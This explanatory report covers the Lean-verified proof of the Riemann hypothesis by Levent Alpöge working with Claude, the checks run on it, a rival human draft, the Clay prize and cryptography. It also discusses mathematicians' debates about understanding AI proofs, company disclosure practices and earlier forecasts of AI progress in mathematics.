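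Claude had already failed once to prove the hypothesis, in Anthropic's August run, but it did prove a theorem about how many zeros obey it. Anthropic says the model raised the share of zeros known to obey the hypothesis, meaning those with β = 1/2, from 41.6% to 67.2%. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* reported at the time that the hypothesis itself was no closer to a solution. Even a share of 100% would not have proved it, because there could still be infinitely many exceptions. They could be as rare among the zeros as perfect squares are among the whole numbers, where the share of squares shrinks to zero although there are infinitely many of them.

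Alpöge's note includes a timeline that he says Claude compiled. The first entry, "Stepanov determinant", is dated 6 October, the day of OpenAI's large release. Thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, which has the longest published extracts from the note, includes a comment attributing that entry to OpenAI. By 20 October Alpöge was trying various approaches, including one based on the distribution of primes, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了*. Several methods were combined on 15 November. The timeline's last entry, dated 16 November, is "GRH", for the generalised Riemann hypothesis.

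Alpöge says he had the two of them combine two quite different ideas from a "toy setting", a simpler problem in which both ideas work. He then guided the work to the corresponding situation for the real problem. After that, he writes, "Claude began to leave me in awe". For example, the argument uses a chain of transformations called theta lifts, and Claude suggested that for a sum over numbers up to X, the chain should have about √X links. He says Claude made tens of such contributions.

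It is less clear who first thought of using a chain. The *Hindustan Times* article "Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis" credits Alpöge, but he writes in the note that ideas from the toy setting "led us to examine" the chain.

Alpöge, a number theorist, had been preparing for this problem since he was a student, but he doesn't fully understand the proof. In a footnote, he says that he is not yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out. He based his description of them on a machine-written summary and warns that it "might make zero sense". IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that he has a limited command of higher-rank automorphic forms, one of the subjects the proof depends on. He intends to learn the argument and write it up properly.

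Claude solved this open problem under human direction, although it did mathematics that its director, Alpöge, couldn't entirely follow. The August run had very little direction and failed. Alpöge's guidance may have made the difference, but the model may also have improved by November, and OpenAI had published new ideas in the meantime. The comparison doesn't show what Claude could have done given only the statement of the problem.

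The announcement came a day after Anthropic's shares began trading. Alpöge called the timing "horrible" and said that the cynical explanation was false. He had messaged Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on the night of the discovery to ask about announcing it, and wrote that "there was a constraint to respect". The timing is not a reason to doubt the proof, because outsiders could check the files without trusting him or the company.

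### How the proof works, as far as people understand it

The argument develops a simple principle: a whole number other than 0 can't be smaller than a positive number that divides it. Pafnuty Chebyshev used this principle in the 1850s to limit how many primes there can be. The number of ways to choose 10 things from 20 is

184,756 = 4 × 11 × 13 × 17 × 19,

which is divisible by every prime between 10 and 20. In general, the number of ways to choose n things from 2n is divisible by every prime between n and 2n, and it is less than 4ⁿ. The product of those primes must then be less than 4ⁿ too, so there are fewer than about 1.39 n/ln n of them. The true number is about n/ln n. Chebyshev's limit is therefore much too loose for the Riemann hypothesis, which requires an error of roughly √n.

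In 1969 Sergei Stepanov used a related idea on a simpler version of the hypothesis, about curves over finite number systems. To show that a set of points is small, he constructed a polynomial that has a zero of high multiplicity at each point. For example, (x − 3)⁵ has a zero of multiplicity 5 at 3. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counted with multiplicity, so if it has a zero of multiplicity 50 at every point in the set, the set has at most 20 points.

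Taking derivatives of the polynomial can detect multiplicity, but whole numbers have no derivatives. Alpöge says that copying Stepanov's argument for them would require "something like differentiating whole numbers". In his proof, the chain of theta lifts replaces multiplicity. A theta lift turns one highly symmetrical function into another with different symmetries.

Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has published an explanation in 15 steps. According to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*, it connects the primes with elliptic curves and theta functions, and one of its central ideas is to build objects whose high divisibility conflicts with a limit on their size. A rough outline of the proof is:

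1. Count, with suitable weights, the primes that stay prime in a larger number system. Among the numbers a + bi, for example, 3 and 7 stay prime but 5 does not. Let E be the difference between this count and its expected value. Limiting E in one direction is enough, because a zero with β above 1/2 would make E swing far in both directions.
2. Use a chain of m theta lifts to construct functions that are divisible by high powers of these primes. This makes it possible to limit the functions' size, and each extra lift tightens the limit by an amount that depends on E.
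3. Show that shifted copies of these functions fill almost all of a larger space of functions. The limit on their size then becomes an upper limit on a volume.
4. Find a lower limit on the same volume. It can't be too small, for much the same reason that a positive whole number can't be less than 1.
5. Compare the two limits. Their largest terms cancel, which leaves a limit on E.

The last step also explains why the length of the chain matters. A longer chain multiplies the effect of E, but part of the error in the argument grows with the square of m. A simplified inequality that behaves like this is

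m · E ≤ x + m²,

or E ≤ x/m + m. If x is 10¹⁰, a chain of 1,000 lifts limits E only to about 10 million, and so does a chain of 10 million. The best choice is 100,000 lifts, which limits E to 200,000. That is √x lifts, the length Claude suggested, and it gives an error of the size the Riemann hypothesis requires.

Step 4 is much harder than it looks in this outline. The proof uses several deep theories from modern number theory to control the denominators of certain fractions. Specialists are still working out how these theories fit together and whether the proof needs all of them. Alpöge expects somebody to simplify the proof massively. AI helped write the longer explanations that followed Rubinstein's, and nobody has yet reviewed them in full.

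### The checks

The proof has 17,374,215 lines of Lean in 175,187 files. Alpöge used Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis, which came from a project that Loeffler and Stoll (2025) describe in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*.

Volunteers made a short file containing only Mathlib's statement, and two programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matches it exactly. Dozens of people compiled the proof and all got the same exported file. According to the Lean community blog, the checkers worked from this export so that malicious code in the original files could not interfere.

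Andrew Sutherland of MIT ran many of the checks and published the results. Sutherland and the Lean community reported that these programs had accepted the proof:

| Program | Who reported it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lean's official kernel | Both | Accepted |
| con-leche | Both | Accepted; Sutherland's run took about 3 minutes |
| con-ron | Lean community | Accepted |
| nanoda | Sutherland | Accepted in about 28 minutes |
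| lean4lean | Sutherland | Accepted all files, five of them only after he raised a computing limit |

Sutherland also confirmed that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* reports that someone rebuilt the project on a computer with no network connection and got an identical 61.5-billion-byte export. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Rubinstein repeated the checks at Waterloo and found no errors.

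It was worth running five checkers because, four months earlier, both Lean's kernel and nanoda had accepted a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture. A false proof of the Riemann hypothesis would have had to pass all five programs in the table, two of which have formal proofs of their reliability. It is hard to imagine this happening by accident, and it would be very difficult to arrange on purpose. Daniel Litt called the proof "exceedingly likely to be correct", but noted that no human understands it yet.

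### Which generalised hypothesis?

The Lean community certified only the original hypothesis, about the zeta function. Sutherland's checks covered five statements, including the generalised hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which include the one for the last digits of primes.

Other number systems have zeta functions too. The one for the numbers a + bi is the ordinary zeta function multiplied by a Dirichlet L-function, so the proof covers it. But the proof doesn't cover the system formed by adding the cube root of 2 to the fractions, because its zeta function isn't a product of Dirichlet L-functions. Alpöge expects to prove what he calls the Extended Riemann Hypothesis "with more time".

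On 29 November Axiom Math announced an extension to some of these other number systems. Root.cz reports that the Lean code compiled in an independent check, but the code assumes three outside results as axioms. Somebody still has to confirm that these axioms match the published theorems.

### The 250,000 pages

Many outlets reported that the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages in ordinary language. The figure comes from a footnote to Alpöge's explanation of why he released only Lean code. He thought it would be inappropriate to post huge, unreadable "slop", but added, "I of course amused myself, and hit 250,000+ pages." Hindustan Times described these pages as a machine-generated draft. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) repeated the number, and The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics.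 It Will Change Everything* presented it as the result of a failed attempt at a readable proof.

On 23 November Alpöge said that the number was a joke and that he finds absurdly large numbers funny, according to WIRED Japan's *AIが数学界屈指の難問「リーマン予想」を証明。人間はその解読に苦闘している*. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that he later apologised for it. The number was believable because the Lean files alone would fill almost 350,000 pages at 50 lines a page. Alpöge admits that the files contain a lot of obvious rubbish, and a team at Anthropic soon published a much shorter version.

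### A rival draft written without AI

Alessandro Masullo had been working on the generalised hypothesis for nearly 12 years, since the first year of his doctorate at Stanford. Rzeczpospolita's *Pracował nad dowodem niemal 12 lat i planował jeszcze rok* gives the history of his 940-page draft, *The Music of the Primes*, which he wrote without AI. His former supervisor, Brian Conrad, had been sending him comments for months. They planned to spend another year on it and have other specialists read it before announcing anything.

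Alpöge's announcement changed their minds. A few hours later Ravi Vakil, a Stanford professor and president of the American Mathematical Society, posted the draft on his blog and asked other mathematicians to check it. Conrad told the *Washington Post* that if they had said nothing, people would have become convinced that human creativity requires AI.

About eight hours after posting the draft, Vakil added, without giving details, that several people had found problems in the argument with the help of AI models. Conrad's assessment had been positive up to then, according to *Гипотезу Римана попытались доказать дважды с публикациями в один день* (2026), but Vakil declined to vouch even for the overall strategy. Datta (2026) reports in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle* that Masullo himself had said the draft was incomplete. Page 522 still contains a reminder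 to state and prove the main theorems about where the zeros are.

Masullo therefore doesn't have a proof, but Alpöge's result doesn't make his project pointless. The draft is about Hecke L-functions, a larger family that includes the Dirichlet ones, so a repaired version would prove more than Alpöge has, and it would be written for people to read. The problems in the draft might be minor or fatal. AI models helped readers find them within hours in an ordinary proof, which Lean can't check until somebody formalises it.

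### The Clay prize

The Clay Mathematics Institute considers an award only after a solution has appeared in a qualifying publication, at least two years have passed since then, and mathematicians have generally accepted it. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* notes that the institute still listed the problem as unsolved on the day of the announcement. Lean files on a personal website probably don't count as a qualifying publication, so the two years may not have started. Even if a journal had published the proof in December 2026, the institute could not have considered it before December 2028.

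The rules allow the institute to divide a prize among several people but don't mention AI, according to Dagens PS's *AI-beviset för Riemannhypotesen håller*. Only people can receive the money, so Claude can't. The institute still has to decide whether someone who directed the work but doesn't understand all of the result has solved a problem in the sense the rules intended.

In early December the institute's president, Martin Bridson, told the BBC that the institute had not decided whether to give Alpöge the prize, and that the rules "were drawn up in a pre-AI era". TRT Haber's *Clay Matematik Enstitüsü, 167 yıllık matematik probleminin yapay zekayla çözüldüğü iddiasını araştırıyor* reports that discussions were continuing. UA.News' *Clay Institute has not decided on $1m Riemann hypothesis prize* adds that the institute will consider the award once formal verification is complete. It is unclear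 what verification remains, since the Lean community certified the proof on 21 November. Bridson may have meant the wider acceptance that the rules require.

### Cryptography

A proof of the Riemann hypothesis would not by itself help people break the encryption methods that depend on large primes. Attackers could already use programs that rely on the hypothesis, because these programs run equally well whether or not anyone has proved it.

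A proof can, however, turn a likely answer into a certain one. Software that creates keys for these methods has to test whether large numbers are prime. If n is prime and does not divide a, then a^(n−1) leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by n. For n = 91 and a = 3 the remainder is 1, so 91 passes. For a = 2 the remainder is 64, so 91 isn't prime. (It is 7 × 13.)

In 1976 Gary Miller introduced a stricter test of this kind. He proved that if the generalised Riemann hypothesis is true, every n that isn't prime fails the test for some fairly small a. Eric Bach later showed that it is enough to try every a up to 2(ln n)², which is about a million values for a number with 1,024 binary digits. Alpöge's proof removes the assumption, so Miller's test is now certain to give the right answer. This makes little difference in practice, because another method has been able to identify primes with certainty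 since 2002 without relying on the hypothesis, and most software tries a few dozen random values of a and accepts a negligible risk of error.

ENTER.CO credits Claude with solving a 25-year-old mystery about the elliptic curves that NIST, the American standards agency, approved for ECDSA, a common method of signing digital messages. The best-known mystery about these curves is the origin of the numbers used to generate them. An answer could settle old suspicions about the curves, but it would not by itself help anyone forge a signature.

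Anthropic has also made an announcement about post-quantum cryptography, which is encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. There are also reports of warnings about an unpublished result. A company's announcement is only a claim until outside cryptographers test it. A reported warning is weaker evidence still, because outsiders can't test a result they haven't seen. Researchers who find a real weakness have good reason to keep the details secret, but they can still let others confirm that they found something. For example, someone who claimed to have a fast way of factoring large numbers could factor one that others chose. Those people could then check the answer by multiplying the factors, without learning the method.

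## After the Riemann proof: understanding, new theories and the human part

Programs have checked the Riemann proof so thoroughly that few mathematicians still doubt the theorem. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, expects people to remember the proof as the moment they realised that AI had overtaken humans at arguably the hardest kind of thinking. Others accept the proof but not that conclusion. A correct proof may contain no new ideas, or teach its readers nothing. It may also have succeeded because of the person directing the AI, or get attention only because a company announced it and not the failed attempts.

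### New concepts or known ones

Mathematicians distinguish proving a statement from building a theory that explains it. By the 16th century they had formulas for solving equations up to the fourth degree, and they spent more than 250 years looking for one for the fifth. In 1824 Niels Henrik Abel proved that no general formula using only arithmetic and roots exists. A few years later Évariste Galois explained why. He studied the ways of rearranging an equation's solutions that leave every algebraic relation between them true, and he called such a collection a group. For every equation, the structure of its group determines whether such a formula exists. Galois's concept also opened a new field, which physicists and chemists now use to describe symmetry.

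It is too early to say whether any AI proof of 2026 contains a concept like this. Jonathan Keating of Oxford told Hindustan Times that OpenAI's quasi-Riemann proof combines many things people had already toyed with but lacked the courage, foresight or mental capacity to put together. At first glance, he thought the full Riemann proof used "completely different ingredients". His colleague James Maynard said nobody could yet tell how much of it was theory building and how much used existing techniques.

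Tao's first impression, in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), is that the proof relies on existing techniques. It appears to use the full power of modern arithmetic geometry and of the Langlands program, a network of proved and conjectured links between number theory and highly symmetrical functions. In March, according to Understanding AI, Tao had said that proving the hypothesis would almost certainly need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between two unconnected areas. Using a chain of theta lifts in place of Stepanov's multiplicity looks like such a connection, even if both ideas are old.

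Zador, in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, concludes that, as far as mathematicians can tell, the proof needed no new kind of mathematics. He compares Claude's approach to Deep Blue's brute-force search at chess. Zador, who says he is not a mathematician, used software to assign each step of several proofs to a field, and calculated how widely each proof's steps were spread across fields. A proof scores 1 if all its steps are in one field, and N if they are spread evenly over N fields. The score measures breadth, not novelty, because the software would probably assign a step based on a new concept to some existing field. The comparison with Deep Blue is also doubtful, because trying sequences of steps one after another could never produce a proof this long. Claude must have had good guidance about which steps to try.

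If the proof contains no new concepts, mathematicians will have overestimated how much theory building their hardest problem required. That would weaken the claim that AI can't go much further without human theory builders, but it wouldn't be evidence that AI can build theories itself. Alpöge thinks the lesson is that mathematicians still lack the right concepts. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes him as saying that any real difficulty is a sign that "our setup is just dumb at the moment".

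### Machines that propose conjectures

Choosing what to prove is another part of theory building, and computers have proposed conjectures for decades. In the 1980s Siemion Fajtlowicz's program Graffiti searched for inequalities that held for every network in its collection, and proposed them as conjectures. One was that in any connected network, the average number of links on the shortest path between two points is at most the size of the largest set of points with no direct links between them. In a chain of three points, for example, the average is 4/3 and the largest such set has two points. Fan Chung published a proof of this conjecture in 1988.

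Techno-Science accepts that machines produce original conjectures, but points out that none has become as important as those of Riemann, Goldbach or Poincaré. This is weak evidence about the systems of 2026, whose conjectures have had no time to become famous. Mathematicians learned how important Riemann's was partly by proving hundreds of results that assumed it. In a fairer test, experts would rank human and machine conjectures without knowing which were which, then measure how much research each had led to ten years later.

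A question can also matter because of its uses. Nautilus' *From Solving to “Digesting”*, written by a mathematician, gives the example of compressed sensing, a theory from the mid-2000s that lets an MRI machine build a good image from far fewer measurements. Its inventors had to understand many fields deeply, develop some new mathematics and ask the right questions. The mathematician believes current AI models would not have known how to ask those questions, which is plausible but untested.

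De Toffoli and Duede (2026) ask in *After Math* whether AI might "solve" mathematics, as people say it has solved chess and Go. Chess has fixed rules and a fixed goal, but in mathematics new concepts, such as groups, create questions that nobody could have asked before. A machine that answered every question now open would therefore still not have finished the subject.

### What a shorter proof explains

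Suppose someone cuts two opposite corners off a chessboard and asks whether 31 dominoes can cover the remaining 62 squares. A computer could try every arrangement and find that none works. But opposite corners have the same colour, so 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other remain. Every domino covers one square of each colour, so 31 dominoes cannot cover the board. This argument is much shorter than the search, and also shows that removing any other two squares of the same colour would make a covering impossible.

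Mathematicians hoped for this kind of explanation for the Riemann hypothesis. In a news report reproduced by Off the Kuff, Maynard says that hardly anyone doubted it was true, but "we really wanted to know why it was true". Brian Conrad, Masullo's former supervisor, called it outrageous that Alpöge had released a proof he did not fully understand.

Tao ranks three results, all announced on 20 November, by how well people had "digested" them. Alpöge, Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu's proof that the Euler equations can blow up without an outside force is readable. The corresponding Navier–Stokes proof still needs to be written up properly, but its strategy is clear. A computer builds an approximate solution that repeats its shape at smaller and smaller scales, and the proof then shows that an exact solution lies nearby. The Riemann proof comes last because it was available only as Lean code.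 All three had heavy AI involvement, so using AI doesn't by itself make a proof unreadable.

OpenAI's proof that Landau–Siegel zeros don't exist became readable within weeks. According to Quanta Magazine, Ben Green of Oxford obtained a simpler proof by talking to GPT-6 Astra, and he claims no human originality for it. Tao called the proof particularly elegant. Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, then used AI to try to make the argument more elementary, which shortened it to three pages. Readers now need to know less to follow it, which is a gain in understanding.

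The Riemann proof shrank much more, but this has helped readers less so far. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, records that Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted two shorter editions of the Lean code on 25 November. Both prove the same five theorems as the original, and the compact one passed six proof-checking programs. McBurnett lists several attempts to explain the proof in plain language, including one by Jimmie Adriazola of Arizona State University.

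| Version | Length | Complete proof? |
|---|---|---|
| Original Lean files | About 17 million lines | Yes |
| Sernau's readable edition | About 300,000 lines | Yes |
| Sernau's compact edition | About 76,000 lines | Yes |
| Rubinstein's explanation, version 2 | 265 pages | No, it relies on 13 unproved hypotheses |
| Adriazola's explanation | 73 pages | No, it takes some steps on trust |

The compact edition is about 230 times shorter than the original. Some of that reduction probably came from deleting unnecessary code. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's bet that most of his code would turn out to be unnecessary. Removing an unneeded lemma makes the code easier to search, but does not help explain why the theorem is true.

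Shortening code can make it harder to read. Sernau's readable edition is four times as long as the compact one. In Lean, a single command can prove that 97 is prime by doing the arithmetic, but this very short proof explains almost nothing. Rubinstein's explanation grew from 164 pages to 265 in a day as he added the objects used in the construction and worked through the simplest case in full.

A better test of understanding is whether people can use the idea elsewhere, just as the colouring argument can be used for other pairs of missing squares. Axiom Math's extension of the Riemann proof to other number systems is a first sign that they can, although the extension still assumes three published theorems and AI may have done much of the work.

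AI can help people digest proofs, but not always well. McBurnett reports that Tao considers AI's record at explaining mathematics "decidedly mixed", because it dwells on trivial points and rushes past the interesting ones. Bryce Kerr of the University of New South Wales, who wrote another version of the Siegel proof, told Quanta Magazine that he generally doesn't read AI papers directly. He asks an AI for the main ideas, tries to fill in the details himself, and asks again when he gets stuck.

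The same tools can check human proofs. McBurnett writes that about ninety people and their coding agents translated Masullo's 940-page draft into Lean and found 293 statements that were false as printed. They also showed that the whole argument rests on one step equivalent to the hypothesis it was supposed to prove. This problem is far more serious than the early reports of errors made clear.

Some mathematicians care less about explanation. Hales (2026) writes in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that what matters to him is the consistency of mathematics and its reliability in support of science. A proof that nobody has read is enough for many such purposes. For example, Miller's test for primes is now guaranteed to give correct answers, whether or not anyone understands why the generalised Riemann hypothesis holds.

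The loss could come later, if people stopped learning enough mathematics to ask new questions or notice that a formal statement was wrong. Daniel Litt sees a chance that human expertise in mathematics will disappear entirely, according to an article carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). *Harvard Mathematicians Divided Over AI's Role in Research and Teaching* (Tang and Zhao, 2026) reports that Melanie Matchett Wood has a similar concern and wants AI to increase human understanding, not leave knowledge stored only in machines.

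### How much the expert contributed

Steven Strogatz of Cornell compares Alpöge working with Claude to a skilful jockey riding a very fast horse. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that Quanta Magazine contrasts Alpöge's months of expert guidance with OpenAI's October results, most of which came from a single prompt.

Those October results and the unit distance proof are good evidence that AI can solve some serious problems without an expert choosing the approach. They don't show that it could have proved the Riemann hypothesis that way. Anthropic's August attempt, directed by someone without specialist training, failed, but one failure is weak evidence that an expert was needed, since even a system that succeeds half the time has an even chance of failing on a single attempt. Claude also had much longer to work on the problem in the autumn.

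Alpöge also had help from OpenAI's October release. He recognised its AI-generated argument about Siegel zeros as a simple version of Stepanov's method and saw what it could lead to. Another AI system reading the same paper might have seen this too.

Gowers's way of measuring difficulty by hints gives a rough idea of how much such direction is worth. If an expert's advice amounts to ten yes-or-no choices, a system without the expert could try all 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. At $10,000 per attempt, that would cost about $10 million, which a large AI company could afford. Thirty choices would give about a billion combinations and cost about $10 trillion. This estimate holds only if the system can list the choices, and an expert's best suggestion may be one the system would never have listed.

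An experiment could separate the expert's contribution from the model's:

1. Choose a set of hard open problems in advance, and give the same model the same budget and an offline copy of the literature up to a fixed date.
2. In some attempts, give the model only the statement of the problem. In others, let a non-specialist tell it to continue or start again. In the rest, let a specialist suggest routes.
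3. Record every message and publish every attempt, including the failures.
4. Compare how many problems the model solves under each condition.

FrontierMath Erdős already tests the first condition but has no comparison with expert help. For the Riemann hypothesis, researchers could take a model trained before 20 November and give it Alpöge's suggestions one at a time to see how many it needs. They would have to repeat this often, because even if twenty undirected attempts all failed, the success rate could plausibly be as high as 14%. A system with that rate would fail twenty times in a row about 5% of the time. Alpöge used an internal model, so only Anthropic could repeat the experiment with the same one.

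### What the companies publish

On 29 October leading mathematicians met at the Royal Society in London to discuss the future of their field. Hindustan Times reports that many were excited about AI's progress but complained that AI companies had released large numbers of nearly unreadable papers while keeping details of other results secret. They said that secrecy makes needless errors more likely and can create an illusion of progress, and that the companies were not keeping their promises to be more open. Kevin Buzzard said that the companies were doing only part of the job.

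OpenAI had announced its Yang–Mills result three days earlier without releasing the proof. It left that decision to its committee of five physicists, who wanted to be convinced that the proof was correct before publishing it. This caution has some merit, since human mathematicians also keep drafts private while they check them. Masullo did so for years, but he made no public claim during that time, whereas OpenAI announced a theorem that outsiders could not examine. OpenAI has responded to another complaint, about the mismatch between its Navier–Stokes paper and the Lean code, by saying that its models may have found two proofs.

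The companies sometimes disclose failures. Anthropic described its unsuccessful August attempt, and OpenAI gave the approximate number of problems behind its October release. Details of failures can be useful. Live Science's *AI's failed attempt to crack the Riemann hypothesis* reports that one failed attempt led a mathematician to a breakthrough.

Without a full record of attempts, famous successes may only show which problems suited AI. Thezvi replies that this suspicion doesn't fit the Riemann hypothesis, because people had named it in advance more often than any other problem as a warning sign of powerful AI. This is a good reply to the charge that someone picked an easy target after the fact, but it doesn't help estimate how often AI would succeed on the next problem of similar difficulty.

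### What mathematicians propose

Many of these complaints are older than the autumn's results. On 2 June a working group of sixteen published the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany, Chavarri Villarello and colleagues, 2026), which the International Mathematical Union has endorsed. The Leiden Declaration's *Signatories* page lists 4,443 names. The working group objects to companies announcing results in press releases without the information needed to evaluate them, and fears that researchers will choose problems because they suit AI. It asks mathematicians to:

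- disclose the AI tools and computing resources they use;
- take responsibility for the correctness of their papers, and give credit only to people;
- continue to publish results in peer-reviewed journals and books;
- support public laboratories that study automated mathematics independently of industry.

The declaration also suggests that journals might require a human description of the central arguments in an AI proof. Alpöge's release would not have met that standard, though the explanations that followed may eventually meet it.

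In September, 25 Fields Medal winners signed a statement saying that the aims of AI companies and mathematicians diverge profoundly, according to Revue21's *Maths et IA*. Bumiller's *Why one of the world's greatest mathematicians is on a 'war footing'* reports that Tao fears companies use mathematics mainly to test their models. Tao also worries that young mathematicians may lose years of work if an AI system solves their problem first.

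Others see an opportunity. In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) expect AI to uncover a large amount of interesting mathematics and want the profession to give up its "ownership culture", in which people compete to be first. They compare proofs to gold coins in a city where strangers arrive who can make gold, which then becomes too plentiful to serve as money. Etingof consults part-time for Anthropic but, according to McBurnett, says he held these views before he started.

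If proofs no longer show how good a mathematician is, universities need something else to reward. In *If math is more than proof*, Sanderson (2026) proposes giving "motivated explanations" academic credit comparable to what people have received for solving open problems. But AI may soon write good explanations too, and then explanations would no longer show a mathematician's ability either. Etingof and Gerovitch partly avoid this problem by relying more on talks, discussion and oral examinations, where a person has to show understanding directly.

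Thirty-two mathematicians from universities, government and industry met at Harvard on 22 and 23 October and reached similar conclusions. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends credit for exposition, new questions and conjectures, formalisation, and partial progress that AI later overtakes. It advises giving less weight to the first proof of a result, especially when AI could produce it with little effort, and preserving ways to contribute without AI. It also suggests that, during the transition, mathematics departments might accept research statements that don't mention future plans. Quanta Magazine reports that the Academy for the Mathematical Sciences, in Cambridge, England, has published an account of the opportunities and risks for pure and applied mathematics, with measures to reduce the risks.

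## Forecasts before and after the breakthroughs

In 2016 AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, surveyed several hundred machine-learning researchers. They gave a median estimate of about 34 years, or around 2050, for AI to match the best students at the Putnam competition. Their median estimate was about 43 years for AI to routinely choose and prove, without help, theorems good enough for top mathematics journals. The Putnam estimate was about 25 years too late, since two systems solved all twelve problems from 2025. The journal estimate is still open because, although OpenAI says most of its October results took a single prompt, people chose the problems. Szegedy's date of about 2029, given three years after the survey, now looks much more accurate.

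### What forecasters said about the Millennium problems

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked a panel for the probability that AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027, 2030 and 2040. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock and Karger, 2025) reports that the median expert gave 60% for 2040. *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* (FRI) gives the medians for 2030 as 20.4% among experts and 20.5% among superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. Mathematicians had solved one of the seven problems in 25 years. At that rate, the chance that anyone solves another in the next five years is about 18%, which is close to the panel's 2030 forecasts for AI.

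For the answer to be "yes", the Clay Mathematics Institute must accept the solution, and five specialists must agree that the AI's part was original, important and probably impossible without AI. Clay can't accept the Riemann proof before December 2028, and it took seven years to accept the proof of the Poincaré conjecture. If it takes that long again, the correct answer for 2030 will be "no", even though Lean accepted a proof in 2026. Dan Mayland, the superforecaster whom the Forecasting Research Institute interviewed, gave a 2% chance for 2027 because of Clay's two-year wait, but 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040.

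FRI's superforecasters also gave a 10% chance that any additional Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026, according to Understanding AI. The Brier score, a standard measure of forecast accuracy, is (p − o)², where p is the probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The 10% forecast scores 0.81 if a proof that Lean has checked counts as a solution, but 0.01 if Clay must accept the solution first, because no proof from 2026 can qualify in time.

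Other questions came from Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts, and Manifold, a market where people bet play money. On Metaculus, clearthis and Caracoa, in *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*, set a deadline of July 2025, and isinlor (2020), in *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?*, set a much later one. Metaculus' *Will another Millennium Prize Problem be solved before 2028?* doesn't mention AI. The Manifold questions were Manifold's *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2030?*, Manifold's *OpenAI discovers the first proof of the Riemann Hypothesis before 2027?* and Manifold's *Will a Human or AI model solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2028?*

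| Question | Forecast | Position in early December 2026 | Terms formally met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI solves one before July 2025 (clearthis and Caracoa) | 1% (November 2024) | Nobody had solved one by then | No |
| Another one solved before 2028 (Metaculus) | 58% (by January 2025) | Riemann proof checked in Lean | Only if Clay's acceptance isn't needed |
| AI solves one before 2030 (Manifold) | 31% (July 2025) | Solutions from OpenAI and from Alpöge with Claude | Not if Clay must accept the proof |
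| The next one is solved by AI (isinlor) | 38% (November 2025) | OpenAI claims Navier–Stokes | Only if its solution counts as accepted |
| OpenAI is first to prove Riemann, before 2027 (Manifold) | 5% (December 2025) | Alpöge and Claude were first | No |
| People and AI together prove Riemann by 2028 (Manifold) | 20%, with 75% on no proof (February 2026) | Done in November 2026 | Not yet, because it needs peer review and a leading journal |

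An event given a 31% chance can happen without the forecast being wrong. Most of these questions also depend on the same two or three results from the autumn of 2026, so several poor scores may come from one shared mistake. The wording caused problems too. The title of Manifold's *Will an unsolved millenium prize problem be solved by AI* gives the end of 2028 as the deadline, but the market closes a year earlier. One user asked where to draw the line between an algorithm that solves a problem alone and one that helps with an intermediate step, and the Riemann proof falls somewhere between the two.

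### Forecasts of dates

Forecasters who had to name a year did worse. Metaculus (2021) asked when someone would disprove the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness conjecture. In October 2025 the median answer was 2081, and the twelve forecasters together gave a 25% chance that it would happen before February 2034. OpenAI announced its solution eleven months after that forecast. Scientific American points out that the solution uses an outside force, so it settles the problem as Clay wrote it but not as many experts imagine it. Alpöge and Buckmaster's November proof needs no outside force, so it should settle both versions if experts accept it.

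For the Riemann hypothesis, the Metaculus median in November 2025 was December 2059. According to thezvi, the median was still in the 2040s in July 2026 and about 2035 a week before Alpöge's announcement. It moved slowly partly because some people never updated their forecasts. In mid-October, ten days after OpenAI's large release, Terence Tao said that the hypothesis needed "something beyond current AI" and suggested "maybe 2050". He gave no probability, so his remark can't be given a Brier score, but few people knew more about both the problem and the models. Claude did no better when someone asked it for the chance of a proof within a 40-day window. It answered 0.05% and called anything above 0.5% "badly miscalibrated".

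Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) has stricter terms, requiring an AI to settle a Millennium problem on its own and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof. Between January 2025 and June 2026, the median forecast moved from December 2033 to December 2035, and the forecast probability of success before 2030 fell from 39% to 27%. This happened even though models improved over the period and one had disproved the unit distance conjecture by June 2026. Only 17 people had answered, so a few cautious newcomers could have moved the median. Neither the Navier–Stokes solution nor the Riemann proof clearly meets the question's terms, because people helped direct both.

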